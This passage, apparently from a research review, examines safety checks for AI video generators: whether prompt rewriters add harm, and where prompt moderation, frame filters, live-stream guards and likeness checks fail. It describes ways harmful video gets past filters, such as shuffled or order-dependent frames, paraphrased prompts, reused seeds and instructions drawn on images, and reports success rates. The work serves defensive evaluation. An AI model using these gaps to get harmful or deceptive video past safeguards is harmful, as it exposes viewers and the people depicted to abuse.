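Rewriting seems more likely to help with some kinds of deception than others. A fraudulent advertisement or fabricated speech would benefit from the same directing as a real one. For 30-second videos, WanPE raised the score for advertisements from 5.00 to 75.00 and for speech from 15.79 to 73.68, though the test set averages only about nine requests for each combination of category and length. Fake eyewitness footage, however, should look as if someone filmed it on a phone, so careful lighting and elegant camera moves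 could give it away.

For violent or sexual content, whether the generator shows what the user asked for matters more than whether experts like the result. Cheng and colleagues have some evidence from an older generator, CogVideoX-5B. On a standard test of whether a video includes several requested objects, the generator scored 46% with the original prompts and 72% with its official rewriting method. These prompts were also ordinary, but unless the rewriter softens or refuses harmful requests, there is little reason to expect it to improve only harmless scenes.

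Language models differ greatly in whether they will help write harmful prompts. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a study of still images, tested five open models of similar size on turning text into harmful scene descriptions. One did so readily and was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, while another mostly refused. A determined user with no skill at writing prompts can therefore find a model that will rewrite them.

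Some evidence suggests that detailed prompts can also help fakes escape detection. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion models with multimodal language models that generate images directly. Longer, more descriptive prompts made the multimodal models' images harder for retrained detectors to identify as fake. The diffusion models' images did not show this effect, so it may not apply to most current video generators.

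### The missing comparison

The obvious test is to generate videos from the same unsafe or ambiguous requests with a service's rewriter off and then on, but nobody appears to have published one. Cheng and colleagues had people rate the safety of finished videos, but they compared rewriters with one another and gave no result for unrewritten requests.

Existing data would allow a rough comparison of how often videos from original and rewritten prompts are labeled harmful. *SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 57,333 generated videos with human judgments of how helpful and how harmless they were. Language models such as GPT-4 and Llama rewrote the prompts behind 42.3% of the videos, and the dataset records whether each video came from an original or a rewritten prompt. Crowdworkers checked each video against 12 categories of harm and gave at least one harm label to about 24%.

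Dai and colleagues do not report that comparison, and it would be hard to interpret. They do not say that they held the generator and seed fixed, so a difference might come from either. The crowdworkers also judged each video together with the user's original request. In one example, a clip of a man holding a syringe counts as harmful because the user asked for drug use, although the man could have been a doctor. If a rewriter softened a harmful request, crowdworkers might still label the video harmful because of what the user typed. The two open generators produced only 8 or 16 frames per clip, which leaves little time for harm to develop.

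Rewriting a prompt can make a video more or less harmful, as two of the published examples show. When a user asked for dead astronauts floating in space, a language model added close-ups of the bodies and specified bright red blood. Annotators found the video more helpful than the one from the original prompt, but less harmless. When a request involved a bath of blood, one rewrite added more blood, splattered over the room, while another replaced the blood with a dark red liquid like cranberry juice. Annotators considered the second video safer.

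Dai and colleagues' closest experiment to an off/on test used a rewriter they trained themselves. For each training prompt, the rewriter wrote five versions, and a video generator made clips from these and the original. Two scoring models rated the clips for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rewriter learned from the prompt with the best combined score. The researchers then generated videos with and without the rewriter from 1,000 held-out prompts, drawn from a pool in which about half were safety-related. Helpfulness improved clearly, but the change in harmlessness was "not pronounced".

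This is mildly reassuring, but this rewriter's training rewarded harmlessness, and most rewriters' training does not. The harmlessness model matched crowdworkers' judgments only 72% of the time. An overall score could also hide it if the rewriter softened openly violent requests but added unsafe detail to vague ones.

Crowdworkers' preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in only 53% of comparisons on potentially harmful prompts, so the human judgments do not show that better video is necessarily more harmful.

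### Added detail and changed wording

It is hard to find out how often rewriters add unsafe detail, because researchers usually count unsafe rewrites without checking whether the unsafe content came from the user or the rewriter. In Cheng and colleagues' test, GLM-4 had a 5.4% rate of unsafe rewrites. These may include many that simply repeated what the user had asked for, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit on added detail. Leng and colleagues considered whether language models make prompts more toxic when they expand them, and listed this as a "failed conjecture".

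So such additions are probably uncommon, at least in the text. But even a low rate would affect many people on a service that rewrites by default.

The evidence that rewriting changes how prompt checks respond is clearer. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026), a study of still images, had GPT-5.4 rewrite harmful prompts from five benchmarks. At least one of two text classifiers flagged all of the original prompts but only 42.7% of the rewritten ones.

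The paper treats the fall as a sign that rewriting cleaned up the prompts, which is plausible because GPT-5.4 may well soften requests. But some rewrites may have kept the scene and removed only the words that the classifiers recognised. The figure counts flags on text, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. If a tenth of the unflagged prompts still produced harmful images, a service that checked only the rewritten text would let through about 57 harmful images for every 1,000 abusive requests. Checking the original text as well would have stopped all of those requests.

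### Reasons to expect little added risk

Rewriting may mainly save time for users who are already experts at prompting Wan3.0. WanPE's gains for detailed requests are some evidence that rewriting also helps skilled users get better results, but the annotators who wrote those requests may not have been experts. People who rely on the base model's safety policy can therefore still argue that skilled users don't need the help.

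Generators may also fail at the complicated scenes that rewriters describe, as they often did with Potter and colleagues' rephrased prompts. Leng and colleagues studied a similar failure in still images. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 50 unsafe prompts and counted how often models produced garbled images. The two diffusion models garbled 66% to 80% of their images, at similar rates for safe and unsafe prompts. None of the five multimodal models garbled more than 5.5%. A moderation tool rated nearly all the garbled images from unsafe prompts as safe, which made the diffusion models look safer than they were.

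A rewriter may remove this protection by turning slang or a vague idea into a plain visual description. The rewriter and generator together might then interpret requests about as well as the multimodal models did. WanPE's results at 30 seconds also suggest that current video generators follow long prompts much better than those Potter and colleagues tested.

A third reason for doubt is that *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found no significant gain from rewording harmful requests in a matched comparison. This is a reason not to assume that elaborate prompts are always more dangerous. But the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the rewordings did not come from a commercial rewriter that plans shots, lighting and sound.

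On this evidence, rewriting seems most likely to add harm by supplying prompt-writing skill, mainly to casual users who would not otherwise learn it. The size of this effect is unknown. Rewriting also changes the prompt's wording, which may matter just as much on services that check only the rewritten text, but hardly at all on those that check both versions.

### An experiment that would settle the question

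Researchers could measure the added risk by running the same requests with rewriting off and on. The requests should include plainly harmful ones, ambiguous ones such as a heated argument, and ordinary ones. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* is a good model for choosing them. Its unsafe prompts are plain descriptions of a subject, action, setting and camera move, with no text optimised to fool a system. Its harmless prompts come partly from real users. A test of rewriting would also need shorter unsafe requests, because a prompt that already specifies the camera move leaves the rewriter less to add.

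A test needs several rewrites and several seeds for each request. Cao and colleagues found that the outcome changed between two seeds for 32% of their harmful requests, so a single pair of videos could easily mislead. The seeds used to score prompts should also be different from those used to select them. In Cao and colleagues' tests, selecting and scoring prompts on the same seed inflated the success rate from 7.5% to 46.7%.

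The filters should be identical in both conditions and record their decisions without blocking anything. Researchers could then count how many harmful videos the generator produced and how many the service would have delivered. They should separately record the checks on the original request, the rewritten prompt and the video. If they saw only what the filters let through, they could not distinguish a safer prompt from a stricter filter.

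Raters should not know whether a video came from a rewritten prompt. They should judge the video first on its own and then alongside the original request, which would avoid the ambiguity in the SafeSora labels. For deceptive video, they should also say whether they would believe the footage was real, because harm labels and preferences for good cinematography don't measure that.

The table gives some possible results for 1,000 videos in each condition. The numbers are illustrative.

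| Possible result | Harmful videos produced | Harmful videos delivered | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting off | 100 | 20 | Starting point |
| On: no change | 100 | 20 | Rewriting adds no measurable risk |
| On: more produced, same number delivered | 200 | 20 | The filters compensate for a riskier rewriter |
| On: same number produced, more delivered | 100 | 60 | The rewritten text or video is harder to filter |
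| On: more produced and delivered | 200 | 60 | The rewriter and the filters both need work |
| On: fewer produced and delivered | 50 | 10 | The rewriter already acts as a safeguard |

The second result would favour relying on the base model's safety policy. The third would be good news for a hosted service, but not for anyone worried about downloaded weights, because users who run the model themselves can remove the filters. Also testing a safety-trained rewriter such as VPO would show how much of any extra harm such training prevents.

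Each request is tested with rewriting on and off, so the analysis can focus on requests whose outcomes differ. McNemar's test, which Cao and colleagues used, does this. Suppose 18 requests lead to harm only with rewriting on and nine only with it off. The test gives p = 0.12, so a split that uneven could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 70 requests with differing outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-to-one split. In Cao and colleagues' main comparison, outcomes differed for about 22% of requests, and at that rate the experiment would need a little over 300 unsafe requests.

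With 12 videos per request in each condition, the experiment would need roughly 7,500 clips, far fewer than Dai and colleagues collected. Outsiders could use openly available filters to run a version of it on LTX-2.5 or H3, whose rewriters and generators can be accessed separately. Only the providers can measure how much harmful video their own filters would let through.

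## What prompt moderation and output filtering each miss

Prompt moderation has to predict from the prompt what the video will show, while output filtering can check the video itself but usually examines only a few still frames. Better classifiers would reduce the mistakes of both, but some would remain because each check examines limited information.

### How prompt checks work

The simplest prompt check is a word list. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes the one in NVIDIA's Cosmos, where software reduces each word to its root form, so that a plural matches the singular, and rejects the prompt if any word is on the list. This is fast and predictable, but it doesn't check what the prompt means. Cao and colleagues ran a keyword filter on prompts whose harm lies in how events unfold, and it blocked 4% of them. A word list can also block harmless prompts,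 such as a director's request for a "shoot" on a beach.

A trained classifier is a language model that a developer has fine-tuned on labelled examples. Cosmos uses one called Aegis, which NVIDIA trained on 13 categories of risk. Aegis has a permissive and a stricter version, and Cosmos uses the stricter one. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for text, images, video and audio, describes several others. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment, so a video service would need something else for gore or the use of a person's likeness. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial" as well as "safe" or "unsafe", so the service must decide how to handle borderline prompts.

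A language-model judge is a more general model that decides whether the service should refuse a prompt. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, such a judge blocked 366 of 374 unsafe prompts and none of 225 harmless ones. The eight it missed did not lead to harmful video. But every unsafe prompt in that test was an undisguised request.

The same researchers then wrote 509 requests that never name a harm. They generated a video from every request, including those the judge would have blocked, and labeled the videos with automatic detectors.

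| Type of request | Requests | Judge blocked (%) | Video was harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies an unsafe situation | 150 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Combines details that are harmless separately | 132 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Opens harmlessly and announces an unspecified change | 97 | 17.5 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary footage in a risky setting | 130 | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Ordinary footage elsewhere, for comparison | 225 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

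The fourth row is the most difficult for prompt moderation. These requests were for things like an amateur boxing match, a slaughterhouse line for a report on the food industry, or a life drawing class. Nearly a quarter led to video that the detectors labelled harmful, although the user hadn't asked for anything harmful. The judge would have refused about a fifth of the requests, which is over-refusal. Some of the videos labelled harmful may have been what an honest user wanted, since a life drawing class normally has a nude model.

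NVIDIA tests for similar failures. Its *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* model page, which includes safety information for the whole Cosmos family, describes "accidental mishap testing", in which a harmless prompt produces unsafe video. NVIDIA considers this the hardest category to test. Another category, "prompt upsampler toxicity", covers cases where a rewriter adds unsafe content while expanding a prompt. The page shows that a developer takes these failures seriously, but it gives no rates for either. NVIDIA designed its own rewriter to avoid objectionable content and counts it as a safeguard, but still checks the rewritten prompts.

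### Why the text cannot settle the matter

A prompt leaves gaps, and the generator fills them differently with each seed. Suppose a prompt leads to harmful video with 20% of seeds. If a prompt check passes it 100 times, 20 harmful videos result. If the check blocks it 100 times, the service refuses 80 harmless ones. No check that examines only the text can do better, because the text is the same every time. With h(y) again standing for the chance that prompt y produces a harmful video, the smallest possible share of wrong decisions is

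$$\min\big(h(y),\; 1 - h(y)\big)$$

This is close to zero when a prompt almost always or almost never leads to harm, which helps explain why the judge did so well on plainly worded requests. It reaches 50% when a prompt leads to harm half the time.

A rewritten prompt specifies more of the video, so a check on it may predict the result better than a check on the user's own words. TrajShield also predicts how the action will develop. In Zou and colleagues' tests on real-world unsafe prompts, it cut the rate of unsafe video to under 6%, from 20% to 48% depending on the generator. But a prediction from text can still be wrong, because the same prompt can produce different videos with different random seeds.

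Sometimes the generator does not use the whole prompt. Potter and colleagues note that Vchitect-2.0 depends on a text encoder limited to 77 tokens, so the end of a longer prompt may be lost. Prompt moderation could therefore block a 300-word rewrite because of words that never reach the generator.

Moderation can also miss harm that arises only when an uploaded image is combined with a prompt. *SafeGen-Bench* gives the example of a photo of two presidential candidates and a request to make them hug. Neither looks objectionable alone, but together they could produce a misleading video. Checks that examined only the text or only the image had a failure rate of 80% across seven of the benchmark's ten categories.

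### How frame checks work

Most frame checks come from image moderation. Software takes some frames from the finished video and an image classifier scores each one for harm. The highest score decides what happens to the whole video:

$$b(V) = \max_{t \in I} s(f_t), \qquad \text{block if } b(V) > \tau$$

Here I is the set of sampled frames, s(f_t) is the harm score of frame t, between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. If the threshold is 0.45 and eight frames score 0.08, 0.11, 0.10, 0.52, 0.14, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.10, the filter blocks the video because of the fourth frame, although the average score is only about 0.16. Using the highest score makes sense because a second of gore can make an otherwise harmless clip unacceptable.

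Developers differ in how many frames they check. The first Sora's checks used one or two frames per second, while Cosmos scores every frame. *SANA-Streaming* describes a design that samples three parts of the clip and blocks the video or sends it to a human reviewer if any sampled frame is flagged. For stricter applications, the paper suggests checking either every frame or short clips.

A filter that checks only some frames can miss brief harmful content. If it samples k of N frames and the harm lasts for d frames at a random point, the chance of sampling any of it is at most kd/N. With eight frames sampled from a 97-frame clip of about four seconds, a harmful moment of six frames would be missed at least half the time. Checking every frame avoids this problem but takes more compute and gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm.

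A developer usually sets the threshold by scoring a collection of harmless clips and deciding what share the check may wrongly block. Cao and colleagues used 30 harmless clips and allowed 5%, which gave a threshold of about 0.45. With so few clips, the threshold depends on the two or three that scored highest. When the researchers redrew the 30 clips at random many times, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.88. A service has far more harmless video to calibrate with, so it should be able to set its threshold much more precisely.

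Image classifiers also make ordinary mistakes. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* found that automated moderation missed a substantial amount of harmful content even in still images.

### Why shuffling defeats a frame check

Imagine a clip in which a child's hand moves towards a lit stove. Played backwards, the same frames show the child pulling away from danger. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, which appeared in September 2026, Cao and colleagues prove that a check that ignores the order of frames cannot tell a harmful clip from a shuffled copy of it. The proof is short:

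1. The check scores each frame on its own, without using the frames before or after it.
2. Shuffling a clip neither adds nor removes frames, so the shuffled copy has the same scores in a different order.
3. The highest number in a list is the same whatever the order of the list.
4. The clip and its copy therefore get the same final score, and any threshold blocks both or passes both.

If π is the shuffle, then

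$$b(V_\pi) = \max_t s(f_{\pi(t)}) = \max_t s(f_t) = b(V)$$

The same reasoning covers a check that averages information from all the frames, because an average does not depend on order either.

If every frame of a harmful clip looks ordinary, a filter that checks each frame separately can block the clip only if its threshold is low enough to block ordinary frames too. A more accurate image classifier would, if anything, make this worse, because it would give each frame a lower harm score.

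The proof holds only for checks that score every frame. If a check samples only eight frames, shuffling the clip changes which frames are sampled and may change the verdict. The proof also does not show that generators make clips that are harmful only when their frames play in order.

### How often such clips get through

Cao and colleagues built their own version of a typical filter from open-source parts, using a keyword filter for prompts and an image classifier called Q16 for frames. They did not test any live service. Most of the videos came from LTX-Video, an open generator, and the prompts came from two T2VSafetyBench categories in which harm is supposed to emerge over time.

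A vision-language model judged whether each clip was harmful, using eight of its frames in order. The researchers counted a filter failure when the model classified a clip as harmful but the frame check passed it.

Of 52 prompts describing harmful sequences of action, 32.7% led to a failure on at least one of four seeds when used unaltered. The failure rate per clip was 12.5%. The 32.7% figure depends considerably on the choice of threshold, varying from 27% to 62% across thresholds from 0.28 to 0.88. Four other open generators, each run with one seed, had rates between 29% and 46%.

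The other category contained 71 prompts in which viewers have to connect innocent elements to find a harmful meaning. None of these led to a failure. This is probably because the generators could not express the connection or the judge did not recognise it, although the filter may have worked.

Checking more frames would have helped a little. The unaltered prompts produced 26 harmful clips that passed the eight-frame check. When the researchers scored all 97 frames, they found an unsafe frame in six of these clips, but the other 20 passed on every frame.

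Paraphrasing the prompts with a language model did not produce a statistically significant increase in failures. The paraphrased versions led to failures for 28.8% of the action prompts, slightly fewer than the originals. For this type of harm, then, the filter is weak even without a rewriter.

The paper's warning about reused seeds follows from simple arithmetic. If each clip has a 7.5% chance of success and a researcher keeps the best of K attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

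$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^K$$

The figure is 37% for six attempts and 64% for 13. Research on defeating video filters has found that determined users can get some harmful video past every common check, but reused seeds may have inflated the reported rates.

### What people made of the clips

Because a model had judged the clips, the researchers also recruited 110 people to rate 61 clips that the filter had passed and the model considered harmful, along with 64 harmless ones. Each participant saw the clips in only one form. The researchers counted a rating above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 as a vote to block, and the table gives the percentage of such ratings.

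| Form | Clips judged harmful | Harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the right order | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| Eight still frames in order | 59.8 | 4.6 |
| Shuffled video | 16.0 | 4.6 |
| Reversed video | 12.9 | 5.0 |
| One frame | 9.8 | 4.6 |

People might rate a shuffled video as less harmful simply because it is too jerky to follow. Reversing a video keeps the motion smooth and changes only its direction, yet the share of votes to block fell even further than it did for shuffled videos.

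People confirmed 87% of the clips that the judge had called harmful. Adjusting for this lowers the main result from 32.7% to 28.5%. The adjustment is approximate because most of the 61 clips came from reworded prompts and none from the originals.

Cao and colleagues then tested whether a detector that uses the order of frames could separate the harmful clips from their shuffled copies. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful clip above a random shuffled one, was 0.74. As the proof requires, a frame check scores 0.50, the same as guessing. People's ratings scored 0.84.

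This makes order-aware detection promising, but does not show that it is ready to use. The detector had an advantage because the same model had selected the harmful clips. The study also tested whether it could tell those clips from shuffled copies, whereas a service would need to tell them from ordinary videos, and the study does not measure how many of those the detector would wrongly block.

### Models that examine the whole clip

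Even if a vision-language model receives the soundtrack and enough frames, in order, to recognise harmful content, it can still miss it. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) tested five models that summarise videos and found that, in most cases, they left out clearly visible harmful content more than 90% of the time. One cause was sparse frame sampling, but the models often failed even when the harmful content was in every frame.

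Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, studied videos that are harmful as a whole although each part is harmless. For example, a clip might cut between two innocent scenes so that the comparison insults an ethnic group, or a voice-over might give an innocent picture an offensive meaning. Human viewers rated the complete harmful videos as harmful in more than 90% of judgments, but the separate parts in only 2.5% to 6.3%. One of the researchers works on Kling, Kuaishou's video generator.

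The table shows how often three commercial models detected harm spread across scenes. A detection counted only if the model flagged the video and explained the harm correctly, so the rates for flagging alone would be somewhat higher.

| Model | General instructions (%) | With a written safety policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.9 | 44.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 |

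All three were right about at least 97% of the harmless videos. When harm depended on picture and sound together, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 15.9% of cases without the policy and 36.4% with it. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Raising the number of frames from eight to 64 changed results by at most 1.7 points in the models that Wang and colleagues tried. But when they trained open Qwen3.5 models on worked explanations of similar videos, detection rose by more than 60 points in the strongest ones, without more mistakes on harmless videos. The trained models also improved sharply on real clips from social media. A provider that wants to catch this kind of harm should therefore train its model for the task before paying to process more frames.

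### Live video

A live video generator sends each piece of video to the viewer as soon as it is ready, so a check on the finished clip comes too late to keep the viewer from seeing harmful content.

Runway described its approach in September 2026, while preparing to release live models. According to McDowell, the service first runs a fast check on the user's input. As the stream plays, the service sends frames to CoPE-B, a moderation model from the company Zentropi, and stops the stream if the model finds a problem. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which keeps it fast. Finally, the service checks the complete video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may be a problem in context.

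The check on the stream takes less than half a second on average, and the viewer is already watching during that time. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked most of the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes led to glimpses of nudity before the stream stopped. This risk seems tolerable for adult nudity but much less so for the worst kinds of abuse, where Runway relies on stricter input checks. The company has not published miss rates or false-alarm rates for the system, and the average gives little information about the slowest checks.

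### Checking only the suspicious parts

*Budgeted Safety Verification*, which appeared in November 2026 and shares two researchers with *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, proposes holding back suspicious video until a model has examined it. The generator in the main tests produces 81 frames in seven chunks, about five seconds of video in all. The researchers measure a defence by its exposure, the number of harmful frames that reach the viewer:

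$$E = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau - 1} u_t$$

Here u_t is the number of harmful frames in chunk t, and τ is now the chunk at which the defence stops the stream. Suppose all 12 frames of every chunk from chunk 3 onward are harmful. If the defence holds back chunk 5, the viewer has already seen chunks 3 and 4, so the exposure is 24 frames, or one and a half seconds. If it holds back chunk 3, the exposure is zero.

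The system has two stages. A small classifier, called the guard, uses the generator's internal calculations to score each chunk before the generator turns them into pictures. Scoring takes 1.8 milliseconds. If the score is high enough, a vision-language model examines the chunk, which takes about a third of a second. The stream stops only if that model confirms the harm.

A false alarm from the guard therefore costs only a short delay, so the threshold can be low. To set it, the researchers recorded the guard's highest score in each of n harmless streams and chose the score at position

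$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting from the lowest. With 112 streams and α = 0.05, this is the 108th. In theory, a new harmless stream of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of triggering the second stage. In a test on other harmless streams, 5.3% did, and the second stage cleared all of them.

The next table gives the results for 374 unsafe and 225 harmless streams.

| Defence | Harmful frames shown | Harmless streams interrupted (%) | Frames checked per harmless stream |
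|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Frame check, 2 per second | 12.10 | 0.9 | 11.0 |
| Frame check, 16 per second | 9.36 | 1.3 | 80.3 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Guard, then frame check | 8.26 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Guard, then video model | 2.35 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8 | 80.1 |

With the guard, the video model checked about a fifteenth as many harmless frames, but viewers saw an average of 1.44 more harmful frames. Checking randomly chosen chunks with a similar amount of computation was hardly better than no defence. The numbers of interrupted streams differed by only a few cases, which may be due to chance.

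The comparison is slightly unfair to the frame checks because they examined each chunk after its release. When the 16-per-second check also held chunks back, exposure fell to 7.27 frames, still three times as much as with the guard and the video model.

The video model was also one of the detectors that had labelled the streams, so the researchers asked 50 people to judge 790 chunks. People agreed with 96.1% of the detectors' findings of harm, but the detectors had missed about one in six chunks that people considered harmful or arguable. On 70 complete streams with human labels, exposure was 48.6 frames without a defence, 3.1 with the guard and video model, and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk.

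#### Harm that appears late

Half of the unsafe prompts began with a request for harmful content, and the other half began with an ordinary scene. The table shows how many harmful frames viewers saw in each case.

| Harm | Frame check: from the start | Frame check: later | Guard and video model: from the start | Guard and video model: later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 4.82 | 27.96 | 0.32 | 1.71 |
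| Violence | 8.36 | 2.36 | 1.04 | 3.71 |
| Disturbing images | 10.74 | 4.08 | 4.39 | 2.34 |
| Harmful sequence of actions | 6.58 | 6.95 | 3.89 | 2.68 |

Harm that appeared late in a stream was not consistently harder to catch. The frame check, at 16 frames per second, did much worse on late pornography but better on late violence. Each figure comes from only 36 to 56 streams, so small differences mean little.

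Checking only the start of a stream clearly fails. When the video model was used this way, viewers saw 3.16 harmful frames if the violence began immediately and 32.34 if it began later.

The guard worked less well when the user changed the request during the stream. Across 360 such streams, exposure was 10.93 frames with no defence, 6.63 with the guard and video model, and 1.48 when the video model checked every chunk. The researchers attribute this to the generator's memory, which still holds the harmless opening, so the pictures change before the signals that the guard uses. Letting users redirect a scene is a main attraction of live video, so a provider would probably have to check every chunk for a while after each new instruction.

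A simple frame check also beat the guard on the 509 requests that never name a harm. At two frames per second, it left 2.08 harmful frames, compared with 3.26 for the guard and video model. Unrequested harm is mostly visible in a single frame, and the researchers had trained the guard on explicit requests. Retraining the guard on some of the new requests reduced its exposure on the rest by nearly a third.

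All the generators in the study belong to one family, so the guard may need more work before it suits other families. The guard also needs access to the generator's internal calculations, which the company running the generator has but an outside moderation service usually does not.

### How to measure the gaps in a real service

Only a prompt check can act on what someone tried to make, but it can't catch content that the generator adds on its own, which requires an output check. How much harm gets past both checks on a commercial service is unknown.

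Outsiders can measure only part of what prompt moderation and output filtering miss, and some tests exclude refusals. In part of their benchmark, Potter and colleagues skipped 25 videos that Luma refused to generate and 70 that Nova Reel refused, mostly for safety reasons. Skipping refusals is reasonable when measuring video quality, but it removes the evidence about the filters.

A provider could measure the gaps by having people review a sample of the videos that its checks passed. They should watch each clip in full, with sound, and then read the original request and the rewritten prompt. For each harmful clip, the provider could record three things:

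- whether either version of the prompt gave the harm away
- whether any frame looked unsafe alone, including frames the check had skipped
- whether the harm depended on the order of events or on the sound

The first would show how much a better prompt check could catch. The second would separate sampling failures from image classifier failures. Detecting clips that met only the third condition would require a model that examines the whole video. For live video, the provider should also count the harmful frames that viewers saw before the stream stopped.

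Harmful clips are likely to be rare among those that pass, so a simple random sample would be inefficient. The human audit in *Budgeted Safety Verification* took samples from different groups of chunks and weighted each by the size of its group. Suppose a service has delivered a million clips, of which 10,000 scored just below the threshold. Reviewers watch 1,000 of those and find 50 harmful ones, then watch 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. The estimate for the whole service is

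$$50 \times 10 + 1 \times 990 = 1{,}490$$

Two-thirds of this estimate comes from a single clip, so the provider would have to review many more low-scoring clips. It could not skip them, because a clip whose frames are harmful only in sequence can score low on every frame.

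## Can the checks protect real people?

A check for identifying content has to determine whether a clip shows a real person and whether that person agreed to be shown. Often, neither is clear from the clip alone.

### How a video comes to identify someone

The most obvious way to depict a real person is to put their name in the prompt. This mainly affects famous people, because a generator can render a face from a name only if its training data connected the two. A private person's name can still identify them if a character says it aloud. A description can also identify someone if it fits only them, such as the office they currently hold.

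Uploads put private people at much greater risk. According to xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, a documentation page from November 2026, the company's main video model accepts up to 14 reference images and three voice references. Someone could use a few photos and a recording of a neighbour to make a video imitating them.

Context, such as a workplace or a town, can also identify someone, and a rewriter may add it unasked. Suppose a user requests a video of a cheerful postman delivering letters in Port Ellery, a town invented for this example. A rewriter will usually make up his appearance, as MiniMax's did for the space captain. But some rewriters, including Grossman and Koenig's, can search the web when a request names a place. If a search returned a local newspaper story about the town's postman, the rewriter might add his white beard, his red van and the three-legged dog on the passenger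 seat. Most people in Port Ellery would recognise him, even though the user had never heard of him and neither version of the prompt names him.

A name check that runs only before or only after the prompt is rewritten can miss a name that appears only in the other version. The table shows what would happen with different versions of the postman request.

| User's request | Rewritten prompt | Name check on the request | Name check on the rewritten prompt |
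|---|---|---|---|
| Names him | Describes him without the name | Catches it | Misses it |
| Describes him | Adds his name | Misses it | Catches it |
| Mentions only the job and the town | Adds the beard, van and dog | Misses it | Misses it |

Checking both versions solves the first two cases. For the third, the service would need a model that detects whether the details together point to one person, and even a good model would often have to guess. A filter that compares faces with a list of celebrities would not protect the postman either. Nobody appears to have measured how often rewriters add details like these.

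### Harmless text with a harmless picture

A harmless photo and a harmless prompt can produce a harmful video, as in *SafeGen-Bench*'s example of the presidential candidates. Someone could also make a humiliating fake of a private person, for example by combining a colleague's office-party photo with a prompt for a woman who falls asleep in a meeting and loses her job.

Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptGuard*, developed a defence that examines the text and image together. They chose 200 unsafe concepts, 50 each for sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity, and made 40 examples of each concept. Every example has safe and unsafe versions of both the text and the image. They combined these into text-image pairs in which the text, the image or both were unsafe.

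The detector uses CLIP, an existing model that represents pictures and words as comparable lists of numbers. The detector adjusts each list using the other, weights them by how much each seems to matter, and merges them. It then scores the result against all 200 concepts. During training, it learned to score the correct concept above the others and the unsafe pair above its safe counterpart.

If the highest score exceeds a threshold, ConceptGuard changes both inputs. An image editor alters the picture to remove the top-scoring concept. For the text, the system takes the 15 top-scoring concepts, finds the tokens most closely related to them, and changes each of those tokens:

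$$t_{\text{safe}} = (I - P)\,t$$

Here t is the list of numbers that represents the token, P picks out the part of t in the direction of the unsafe concepts, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves t unchanged. Subtracting P removes the unsafe part and keeps the rest, much as removing the eastward part of a north-east arrow leaves one that points north. The system does this only during the early steps of generation, so the later steps can still follow the original prompt.

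The detector classified 97.6% of test inputs correctly, compared with 91.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large general-purpose vision-language model. Its advantage was greatest when only the picture was unsafe (94.4% compared with 83.7%). On 2,085 new pairs adapted from T2VSafetyBench, it scored 96.0% and Qwen scored 88.2%.

Ma and colleagues then generated videos from 100 unsafe inputs with CogVideoX. Qwen judged which ones were harmful.

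| Intervention | Harmful videos (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| SAFREE, which changes only the text | 80 |
| Removing randomly chosen concepts from one category | 60–68 |
| Editing only the picture | 62 |
| ConceptGuard | 10 |

Even removing randomly chosen concepts prevented between a quarter and a third of the harmful videos, so part of the improvement may come from changing the inputs in any way. Most of the improvement still depends on finding the right concepts and changing both the text and the picture.

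These results show little about the colleague's photo, because in every unsafe pair tested, at least one half is unsafe by itself. The four categories in the training data also don't cover a person's likeness. ConceptGuard removes unsafe concepts, which don't include ordinary faces.

### Instructions drawn on the picture

Some generators also follow marks on an uploaded image. A film-maker can draw an arrow on a photo of a street to show which way a car should go. *VPA-Guard* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visual instructions could lead to harmful video when the written prompt showed little sign of harm.

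The researchers tried 452 unsafe inputs on four generators. Without added defences, the success rate ranged from 74.8% on Veo 3.1 to 100% on Wan 2.7, according to an automated judge. Its assessments of how harmful the videos were correlated only moderately with those of human experts (about 0.55), so the exact rates are uncertain.

The researchers' defence keeps a collection of 42 known attacks, each with an explanation of why it leads to harm. For each new request, the system finds the most similar attacks and gives them to the generator as warnings. If the generator still makes a harmful video, another model analyses the failure and adds it to the collection.

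This lowered the success rate from 81.2% to 44.9% on Hailuo and from 99.6% to 61.2% on Kling. The average reduction of 44.2% is relative, although Sun and colleagues describe it as absolute. Hailuo's rate, for example, fell by 36.3 percentage points, or 44.7% of its original value. The defence hardly helped with one type of visual instruction. It led the generators to refuse 12.8% of legitimate edits on average, or about six out of 45.

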